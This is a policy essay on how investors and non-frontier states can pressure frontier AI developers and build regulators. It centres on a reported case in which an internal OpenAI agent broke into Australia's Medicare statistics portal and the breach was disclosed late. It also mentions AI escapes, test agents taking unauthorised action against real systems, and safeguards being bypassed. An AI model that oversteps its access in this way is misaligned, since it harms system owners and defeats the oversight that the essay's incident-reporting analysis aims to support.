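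Under US securities law, people who bought shares in an offering can generally sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer falsely claimed there that an outside evaluator had checked its safeguards, and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $63 because the truth came out. Buyers of 980 million shares could claim up to $19.6 billion, whereas the maximum fine for a false statement under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

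However, this law compensates investors who overpaid and doesn't cover outsiders the developer endangers. A developer that openly disclosed a reckless practice would owe its shareholders nothing for it.

### What a new shareholder can change

In the filing, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the result of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". Suppose a public pension fund proposes that the company publish every embedded evaluator's findings, and all Class A shareholders vote in favour. The founders can still use their single share to defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9%.

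The fund would do better to try to persuade four of the founders. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so a proposal with 60% support would pass. Otherwise the vote only shows the founders what other shareholders think. US rules have long required investors to own shares for at least a year before putting a proposal on the ballot, so people who bought at the listing would probably have to wait until late 2027.

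Shareholders who want faster releases face the same barrier. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the structure also makes it harder to take over the company against the founders' wishes or to vote out directors. The structure protects the founders' decisions whether they delay a model or release one too early.

Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can also sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose. They must hold at least $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Courts will usually accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest. A lawsuit might succeed if the board never considered a danger, but probably not if it considered the danger and accepted it.

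Shareholder resolutions may achieve little when a founder controls the vote, as Meta's experience shows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, says that Meta resisted shareholders who tried for years to raise child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk but could not make the company act on it.

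Dissatisfied shareholders can sell, though most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing, and its founders and largest holders up to 365. Selling affects the developer mainly when it wants to issue new shares. If sales by worried investors lowered the price by 2% just before an $80 billion offering, the developer would raise $1.6 billion less. If it had no offering planned, the buyers would replace the sellers. In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic for $884 million, according to Augment, and the money went to FTX's estate. Lower share prices also hurt staff paid in shares, which may give them a reason to listen to investors.

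An index fund holds every company in a list such as the Nasdaq-100, so its managers can hardly sell the shares of one company they dislike. Anthropic could become eligible for that index after 15 trading days, and if the index added it, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares. Their managers can't threaten to sell those shares or win a vote at Anthropic, so they can only talk to the company privately or criticize it publicly.

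### Which investors lose from a risky release

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can add $50 billion to its value by releasing a model early. The release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the developer and takes $20 trillion off the value of the stock market, including the developer's shares. The expected loss to the market is 1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion, four times the gain.

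| Investor | What it holds | Gain from release | Expected loss from disaster | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | 1% of the developer | $500m | $100m | +$400m |
| Cloud company | 10% of the developer, plus a contract to sell it computing | $7bn | $5bn | +$2bn |
| Lender | A $10bn loan to the developer | Nothing | $100m | −$100m |
| Index fund | 1% of every company | $500m | $2bn | −$1.5bn |
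| Public pension fund | 0.1% of every company | $50m | $200m | −$150m |

The cloud company's gain includes $2 billion of profit from selling more computing, and its loss includes an assumed $400 billion fall in its own value from the disaster. Without the extra sales, it would only break even. The venture fund favours the release unless the chance of disaster is above roughly 5%, while the index fund's clients lose if it is above 0.25%. If the chance is between those two figures, investors disagree about the release even if they agree on how likely disaster is.

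Pension funds and index funds seem to have a reason to support safety, because they own shares in the companies that an AI disaster would damage. The company that manages an index fund has less reason, because its clients bear the loss. If it charges a fee of 0.05% of assets a year, an expected loss of $1.5 billion to its clients costs it about $750,000 a year in fees. It would have little reason to hire a team of AI experts to prevent that, particularly since rival fund managers would benefit just as much from their work. A public pension fund has a better reason to pay for expertise, because it keeps the whole benefit for its members and may have to pay them for decades, but it usually owns less of each company.

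The result also depends on how the release affects other companies. If the model made them more productive and added $300 billion to their value, the whole market would gain $350 billion against an expected loss of $200 billion, and the diversified investors would favour the release too. If the developer's $50 billion came entirely from its rivals, the diversified investors would gain nothing in return for the risk.

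A rival may release a similar model anyway, so stopping this release might cut the chance of disaster only from 1% to 0.8%. That would save the market $40 billion and cost it $50 billion. To do better, the diversified investors would have to ask every developer to wait. Their request would be more credible because they own shares in several developers, but helping competitors coordinate could raise antitrust problems. A developer that estimates the chance of disaster at 0.01% can also tell the same pension fund that the release is a good investment.

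### Whether capital needs override safety

Some critics of AI companies argue that investors' preferences hardly matter, because only investors seeking the highest returns can supply the money that frontier models require. They say a developer that put safety first would lose its funding, and then its place at the frontier. OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 fits this argument. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days.

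Anthropic's finances also give the argument some support. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at the same rate, which is less than the payments due. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if its models do not learn to build their successors. Investors without votes do not need to demand growth if the company has already signed contracts that it can pay for only by growing.

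But Anthropic does not need to grow immediately. Its cash in September, the roughly $79 billion from the public offering and the $26 billion private investment total about $237 billion, more than three times what it owes in the first year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei promising, on the day of the listing, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Eleven days later he postponed pre-training until January. A developer with little cash could not have delayed so easily, so raising a lot of money may make a short delay more likely. A long delay would be harder, because the payments would continue while growth slowed.

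Investors also supplied this money after Anthropic had warned them that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That is evidence against the strongest version of the capital argument, in which investors refuse to fund a company that might put safety before profit. It doesn't show that they wanted more safety, because they may have doubted that Anthropic would give up much profit, or expected it to grow fast enough to make up for any delay.

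Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit status, but the share price doesn't show whether they did. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares, against the $2 trillion discussed in early October. The lower value could also reflect its slower growth in the third quarter or a weak market, since Stan notes that American share indexes were at seven-month lows on the day it listed. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) included governance in its scorecard for the company and said the score could change once investors knew whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. PitchBook treated clear control as valuable, which doesn't mean it wanted safer models.

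Investors seldom refuse shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class fell slightly behind. These returns help explain why investors accept weak voting rights, but they do not show that weak voting rights improve performance, because the most promising companies may be the ones that can impose such terms.

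Some investors see a commercial reason for developers to be careful. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* quotes Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research as saying that the more immediate concern was whether "model misbehavior" would stop these companies from growing. An investor with that concern, like most customers, may care little about rare disasters. The article also reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own listing in June, but that Altman had signalled it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. The need to explain recent incidents to the public may discourage a developer from listing, even if a listing would do little to discipline it.

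Investors have taken little publicly known action on frontier safety. They have praised developers' values, accepted structures that limit their own power and scored those structures for pricing. But no major investor is publicly known to have withheld money from a frontier developer until it passed a safety test. As an easier first step, a public pension fund could send every developer it invests in the same short list of questions about escapes, unfinished tests and uninsured losses, and publish the names of those that refused to answer.

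## What leverage a non-frontier state has

Most countries are *non-frontier states*, where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Their governments have no stake in any frontier developer, and they cannot license one or tax most of its profits because it trains its models abroad. They have to bargain with what they can offer or withhold: customers, public contracts, electricity, parts of the chip supply chain, or an alliance with other governments. A threat works if the developer would lose more by refusing the state's terms than by accepting them, and believes the state would carry out the threat despite its own losses.

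### Customers and public contracts

Suppose a country provides 1% of a developer's $40 billion in annual sales, and half of the revenue from that country is profit. Losing those sales would cost the developer $200 million a year. By threatening a ban, the government could get the developer to run a $20 million test, but not to accept a delay that would cost it $1 billion. If the country's businesses and hospitals get $600 million more in value from the model each year than they pay for it, a ban would cost them three times as much as it would cost the developer, so the developer could guess that the government would back down. If they could switch to a rival's model and keep $550 million of that value, the ban would cost them only $50 million a year and the threat would be believable.

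Indonesia and Malaysia appear to have succeeded in pressuring xAI, partly because users can easily replace a chatbot that makes images. In January 2026 they became the first countries to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). About three weeks later, Indonesia said it would let Grok return. Malaysia also restored access after the company promised more safeguards (Arab News, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*).

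The blocks themselves did little, because Grok remained available in both countries, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. Britain had also threatened action and the EU had opened an investigation, so it is unclear which government obtained the concessions. A company also loses little by giving up images that embarrass it everywhere, and would resist much harder if a government demanded that it slow its training.

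A government can more easily refuse to buy a model than ban it, because private customers keep their access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts purchasing by EU public authorities at about €2 trillion a year. If 0.1% of that went to frontier models and the developers kept 30% of it as profit, together they would have €600 million a year at stake. A government that refuses a model may leave its own agencies with a worse or more expensive tool.

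The easiest option for a state buying AI is to ask suppliers for evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's 2026 procurement guideline specifies what evidence suppliers must produce, wherever they built the model. Favouring local suppliers is legally harder, because World Trade Organization and EU rules limit discrimination against foreign bidders. Brookings recommends that states use the security exceptions to these rules aggressively.

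### Electricity and chip machinery

A developer that is short of computing power may care more about a site with a grid connection than about a small country's customers. The state can credibly refuse a permit for a data center, because it would lose only a project that does not exist yet and would keep the electricity for its own factories. But the developer can build elsewhere, so a refusal deprives it only of whatever advantage the site has over its next-best option. If five countries offer similar sites, that advantage is close to nothing.

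The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, according to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. The country gained access to advanced models but still depends on American technology.

A few countries control inputs that developers cannot get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea is a leading producer of the memory those chips need. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines, developers would keep the chips they already had but lose some of their future supply. This would hurt careful developers as much as careless ones, and ASML would lose those sales.

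The United States could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautious alliance of these countries might face new conditions on American processors and cloud contracts, or pressure through security ties. It therefore argues against using chip inputs as a threat. The policy writer Leicht calls doing so "economically suicidal" in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. These inputs are more useful for defence, because Washington has a reason not to cut off an ally whose machinery it needs.

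### Acting together

If ten countries like the one in the example threatened a ban together, the developer would risk losing $2 billion in a year, more than the $1 billion the delay would cost. But if six of them withdrew, the other four could threaten only $800 million, which is $200 million less than the cost of the delay. The developer would therefore gain by paying the six up to $200 million in total, or about $33 million each, to leave the group. A country that accepted would also no longer risk losing the model.

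Brookings proposes two rules to hold such a group together. Members would have access to shared computing, shared models and one another's public contracts only while they contributed, and a supermajority would decide how to allocate major resources, so no single member could block a decision. It contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no product that a single party was responsible for.

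The US government may object even to a well-designed group. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The State Department has drafted a letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of American allies. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter.

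### Whether one market's rules change a model everywhere

A single large market would need fewer allies if developers applied its rules worldwide. Many companies did this with the EU's privacy law, an example of the *Brussels effect*. Schwab and colleagues describe the dispute over whether AI rules will spread the same way.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argues that AI developers mostly won't follow EU rules outside Europe. Companies rebuilt their data storage systems to obey the EU's privacy law, and then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documents only to European customers. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose safeguards may eventually require changes to the model itself. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program gives that exception more weight, arguing that the safety measures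 in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model, and that adapting a model to each country would cost so much that companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere.

Both arguments depend on the cost of keeping two versions of a model. Suppose a safeguard makes a model slightly less useful, which costs its developer $100 million a year in profit outside Europe. If the developer can switch the safeguard off elsewhere for $2 million, it will. If it would have to train and maintain a second model for $500 million, it will keep the safeguard everywhere, or withhold the model from Europe if it earns less than $100 million a year there.

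The Code contains measures of both kinds. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists several ways to reduce a model's risks and secure it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the duties to involve outside evaluators and publish summaries.

| Measure in the Code | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
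| Protecting an unreleased model from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Releasing the model in stages | Easily |
| Having outsiders evaluate the model | Hardly, if every country gets the same model |
| Sending a full report to the AI Office | Yes |
| Publishing a summary | No, because anyone can read it |

The Code generally lets the developer choose among suitable safeguards. A developer that wants to limit its changes to Europe can therefore choose staged release over filtering, if that still reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Iradukunda is right about measures that change the model, but the Code may not always require such a measure. The Grok episode led to both global and local restrictions. X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing anywhere in the world, while xAI restricted the generation of such images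 only where they were illegal.

It is hard to tell how much the Code has changed companies' behaviour. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised voluntarily. Where the two match, a company's behaviour is not evidence of European influence. California now requires some of the same documents, which makes the Code's effect even harder to isolate. Companies that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, have to find their own way to comply with the AI Act, according to The Decoder.

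Documents written for one regulator can be useful abroad even if the models stay the same. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that every report to the AI Office include a standard summary of which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. An Australian official could then judge the evaluation without repeating it. A developer loses almost nothing by sending Australia a report it has already written for the AI Office, so even a small market has enough leverage to ask for one.

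### Leicht's case for securing access

Leicht thinks smaller states should stop trying to constrain frontier development. He counts rules on market access as constraints, because a developer that must change its training to enter a vital market is in effect subject to a rule on training. In his view, such rules spread best while few politicians are paying attention, and companies then build routines around them that survive later opposition. AI rules can no longer start this way because politicians are already paying attention, and a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the US government to fight it.

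He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American voters may come to see safety rules as a foreign imposition, and governments elsewhere distrust advisers who want them to use scarce national leverage on a global cause. He thinks safety advocates should instead help these governments defend against criminals who use AI, prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and avoid conflicts that uneven access to AI could cause.

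President Trump's threats and the lack of any EU fine for the summer's escapes support Leicht's prediction about enforcement. But OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports in Brussels and handed over documents. Leicht doubts that these disclosures add much to California's SB 53, yet European officials have no right to read the confidential reports that developers send to California. His argument is therefore much stronger against rules that would force a developer to delay a model than against rules that require it to share information.

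Governing deployment also requires that information, because without the developer's test results a hospital may not know which uses to restrict. According to Schwab and colleagues, most of these states' rules already apply to deployment, so Leicht's advice would change their diplomacy more than their laws.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three dangers to a country's access to AI. First, a supplier may raise its prices, which a country can resist by making it easy to switch to another. Second, a supplier short of computing power may slow the country's service and blame circumstances outside the contract. Using several suppliers in different places helps, and so does having computing power at home. Third, a supplier or its government may cut the country off. No affordable policy removes this danger, but a country can keep secure computing power for its most sensitive work and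 help an ally maintain a model slightly behind the frontier.

### Building alternatives or acting as a broker

Brookings agrees that these countries cannot match the United States, but wants them to build more together. It proposes starting with AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers may care more about control than price. Governments would commit in advance to give a share of their purchasing to the group's suppliers.

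Leicht warns against making businesses use inferior local products, and would give national developers only limited support that does not discriminate against imports. Brookings partly meets this objection by focusing on critical systems. The cost is a harder problem. Brookings estimates that its plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions. The members would also still depend on American suppliers, since Noetra, the Japanese project the plan would build on, intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The plan would improve a state's bargaining position mainly by giving it an alternative, which makes it more believable that the state would refuse to buy.

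Chatham House says a state's strategy should depend on its circumstances. A state with a strong industry can specialise in one part of the supply chain. Others can align with one superpower, share resources with neighbours, or hedge by combining several suppliers. An aligned state gets access quickly but has few alternatives if its patron changes policy. Hedging leaves a state with more options, but it needs engineers who can make competing systems work together.

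A state might also gain influence as a go-between. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both the United States and China. Because outsiders cannot fully understand an AI model by inspecting it, trust depends on audits and certificates, and neither superpower readily trusts the other's. Tran argues that these states gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning with each side on selected issues, and translating between their rules.

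If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would need someone to confirm that the other was complying, and Singapore might be acceptable to both. But Singapore could do this only if the developers or their governments gave it access. The draft Pax Silica letter also suggests that Washington may tolerate less ambiguity than this strategy needs. Kazakhstan has already joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation, so its treatment will be an early indication of how much ambiguity Washington will accept.

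### A data centre in exchange for access

Suppose a state offers a developer a site with 300 megawatts of power, connected in three stages of 100. The developer's next-best site would be ready a year later, and the wait would cost it $600 million. Hosting the developer would cost the state $200 million, including power lines and electricity that local factories could have used. A deal is possible if the terms cost the developer less than $600 million and are worth more than $200 million to the state.

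The state asks for four things: a tenth of the computing for local users at a fixed price ($150 million), new models on the same day as American customers ($50 million), full test reports before each release ($20 million), and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours ($30 million). Together these cost the developer $250 million, so it can accept. If the state also demanded the right to delay any release, at an expected cost of $500 million, the developer would build elsewhere. If another country could offer a similar site only a month later, the developer would pay at most $50 million. That would just cover the reports and notices, and the state might do better to keep its electricity.

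| Term | Would the state notice a breach? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the computing for local users | Yes, from usage records | Withhold the next stage of power |
| New models on the same day as in the US | Yes | Keep part of a deposit |
| Full test reports before release | Yes if a report is missing, perhaps not if a test is | Withhold the next stage of power |
| Notice of serious incidents | Only if someone else reveals the incident | Keep a large deposit |
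| Access even if Washington forbids it | Yes | Very little |
| No unsafe training in other countries | Hardly ever | Very little |

A three-month delay to one stage of power would cost the developer $50 million. That is enough to make it deliver a report that costs $20 million to produce, because the state would certainly notice if the report didn't arrive. Incident reporting is harder to enforce because the developer might conceal an incident without the state finding out. If concealment saves the developer $30 million and the state discovers one concealed incident in four, the penalty on discovery must exceed $120 million to deter it. The contract would therefore need a deposit of more than $70 million, forfeited on discovery, in addition to the delay.

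Once the developer has all 300 megawatts, the state has no further stage to withhold. It could switch off the power, but that would also shut down the computing its own hospitals use. The deposit should therefore last as long as the contract and stay in a local bank, so that the state can collect it without suing in a foreign court. A fixed share of the building's computing is easier to enforce than a promise of "priority access", because the state can measure whether it received its share.

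No deposit would make a developer defy its own government. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

A contract can at least settle what happens during such a suspension. Chatham House advises governments to write down the conditions for suspending access and to negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. The contract could allow the state to stop supplying cheap electricity, recover part of its costs from the deposit and let another company run its own models in the building. That last right is worth less if the chips inside are American, because Washington may also restrict who can use them.

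## Building regulatory capacity in a non-frontier state

A state that bargains for a developer's test reports needs people who can interpret them and an office that can act on the findings. In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a working paper surveying what twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer have built so far. They are still inviting corrections.

Five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and recorded 205 gaps where a full search found nothing. An AI model helped extract most of the records, but a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the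 results for every jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of these, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The documents name 144 ministries, regulators and other bodies, nearly four in five of which existed before they took on AI. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that tests models, but only the European AI Office can act on the results.

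The 22% is based on a count of sections, so a long, weak statute adds more to it than a short, strong one. The survey also leaves out national security law, staff and budgets. Guidance can also bind companies more than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks its licence. The figure therefore probably understates the pressure on local companies. It is a better guide to the pressure on foreign developers, because they have no local licence to lose.

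### The Medicare breach

Australia's new AI Safety Institute was one of these testing bodies without powers. The National AI Plan gave it A$30 million to monitor harms and advise the government, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, and left enforcement to existing regulators.

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The table draws on government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

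| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it internally (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email until Services Australia's staff noticed it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email until they confirmed the weakness | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 9 days |

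OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

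The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor. The delays are more worrying, because a more harmful breach could have met the same delays at OpenAI and in the government. They can also be used to test a plan for building a regulator. A government could choose a few duties, assign them to a body, hire technical staff, secure access to models, open a channel for reporting incidents and grant the body power to act, roughly in that order. The reporting channel can come earlier, because it costs little and needs few specialists.

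### Choosing a few duties

Australia is considering six duties for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, quickly notify the government of incidents, allow independent assessment, publish safety frameworks, and respond to changes in standards.

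A small state could begin by requiring companies to report incidents and submit to independent assessment. Both requirements would give officials information they lack, and officials can tell fairly easily whether a company has missed a reporting deadline or refused an assessor. Judging whether a company has managed its risks well takes expertise that the state has yet to hire.

Kenya's 2026 AI bill would require developers to assess risks and test their models, but it is still in committee, and the country has no binding law on general-purpose AI. Brazil's comparable bill has been pending for more than three years. Singapore moved faster by publishing testing methods and governance frameworks, but developers can ignore them. A short law with only two duties might pass sooner than Kenya's broader bill, and unlike Singapore's frameworks, it would bind developers.

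The law also has to define which models it covers. A state can save effort by borrowing an existing definition, and a new one would create more work for developers and officials without making anyone safer. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU's threshold but outside South Korea's rules.

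A duty with no deadline is likely to fail. Of the 27 incident-reporting provisions in the survey, only three include both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. This requirement would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the breach.

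### Putting one body in charge

An existing regulator can start quickly because it already knows the companies it supervises and has powers over them. But it may have no authority over AI developers. South Korea's financial regulator, for example, asks banks to report serious AI incidents, but its guidance does not apply to the developers whose models the banks use. AI failures may also fall outside a regulator's existing rules. Schwab and colleagues point out that an incident with no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment might not trigger any existing reporting duty.

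EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) described the same gap in Australia a year before the breach. It is a press release for a study that consulted 64 experts. The study's lead author, Greg Sadler, said that the medicines and aviation regulators were well placed to manage AI in their own fields but that nobody was in charge of the broader risks.

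A new regulator can cover those risks, but it needs a statute, a budget and probably a year or more to recruit staff. Until then, a government could name an existing agency as the lead, preferably one that already handles emergencies, and leave hospitals and banks to their own regulators. It can check for gaps in this arrangement by asking each agency who would deal with an escaped AI agent and seeing whether any two name each other, which would mean that neither is in charge.

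Australia has opted for a new regulator, and the country's AI Safety Institute will assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In September, OpenAI had no obvious office to notify and wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. A lead agency would have removed that excuse, although a company of OpenAI's size could have contacted the government directly.

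### Hiring people who can test models

The UK AI Security Institute is the usual template for a state that wants its own experts. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, which has since hired more than 100 technical staff. They test what frontier models can do, try to defeat the models' safeguards, and measure how much more users can do with a model than without one. In 2025 they found several ways around GPT-5's refusals, according to EIN Presswire.

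Few smaller states can recruit on that scale. Chatham House says they cannot match American pay, and that even Britain has struggled to keep its researchers. After Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, a steady stream of AI specialists left for the United States.

A state can instead borrow academics or hire contractors. The European AI Office has contracted METR to help assess loss-of-control risks. Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff, but much of their knowledge leaves with them, and someone in government still has to know when to question their results. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people?" about the government's new plan.

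Besides salaries, a testing institute has to pay for sealed test environments and computing. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. A new unit that tests hacking skill without a properly sealed environment could cause the kind of incident it exists to prevent. Computing is also expensive. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said its search for past incidents was costing more than US$500,000 a day, or about A$717,000. At that rate, the A$30 million for Australia's institute would last six weeks.

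A regulatory unit is in trouble if its technical posts are still empty after a year, or if its reports only repeat the developer's figures. A useful early test is to ask its staff to reproduce one published result.

More evaluators in Canberra would probably not have found the Medicare breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undetected without OpenAI's email, because the evidence was in the company's records. Better staffing at Services Australia could have shortened the response. Its security team first saw the email on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday.

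### Getting access to models

Britain's institute has no statutory mandate, so it tests only the models that developers choose to submit. Japan's guideline for government buyers requires checks before a system is released and after a major update to the model, but it binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government. The EU has a legal right to evaluate models. A small state may also be able to offer electricity or a data-centre site in exchange for access to models.

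A voluntary agreement requires little from the government, but the developer can narrow the access it gives whenever the results become embarrassing. Outside evaluators report that access varies and that they often get days with a model when they need weeks. A legal right to access is harder to withdraw, though a developer with few customers in the country might leave rather than comply. Access is inadequate if the unit sees models only after their public release or in the week before it.

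The agent in the Medicare case was an internal model without the usual public safeguards, so Australian officials would have learned little about it from testing ChatGPT. A small state is unlikely to win access to every internal model. It could ask for less, such as a summary of what each internal agent is allowed to connect to and how the company monitors it. Such a summary would have given officials a reason to ask how OpenAI would notice if an agent broke into a website.

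### Opening an incident channel

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, but nobody there noticed it until Friday afternoon. The inbox received many hoaxes and staff checked it once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. At that speed, checking the inbox once a day is too slow even if staff never miss a check.

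Staffing a dedicated desk around the clock is fairly expensive for a small state. Covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes five or six people, allowing for leave. At $100,000 each, six would cost $600,000 a year. Most governments could add AI incidents to an existing emergency desk's work for much less. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security centre, but messages from the inbox did not reach it quickly.

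India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its cyber agency within six hours. Kenya promised a reporting channel in its national strategy but has not yet created one. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not set the level, so a company cannot tell which incidents to report.

The desk also needs a contact list. In Australia, the cyber agency heard about the report five days after the email, and the AI Safety Institute after nine. Forwarding the report to everyone on such a list would have avoided most of that nine-day delay. A government can test this by sending itself a mock report on a Friday night and timing how long it takes to reach the minister.

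Meetings between leaders are a poor substitute. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive in September, about a week before the government was formally told.

A good channel helps only if the company uses it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for publication. On 16 September the company published six reports of misbehaving models without mentioning the Medicare breach. A company may have good reason to delay publication until the victim has fixed a weakness, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information.

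### Granting the power to act

A government can give enforcement powers to its testing body or to a separate regulator. The European AI Office combines the two roles. Australia plans to separate them. The institute would assess models, and the new regulator would impose penalties for security failures, late notices and refusals to allow independent checks.

Separating the institute from the regulator may help the institute keep voluntary access, because developers are more likely to speak openly to scientists who cannot fine them. But the regulator may then ignore the institute's findings or never see them. The law could require the institute to report any serious finding to the regulator, and the regulator to state within 30 days what it will do. If the regulator leaves several findings unanswered, the separation is not working.

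Enforcement also needs lawyers and investigators, and one contested case against a frontier developer could use up a small regulator's legal budget. A poorer state can instead rely partly on the European AI Office, which has powers the state lacks. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country keep a database of serious incidents, using the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the Office. Kenya could do this before its own bill passes, although the Office would decide which cases to pursue.

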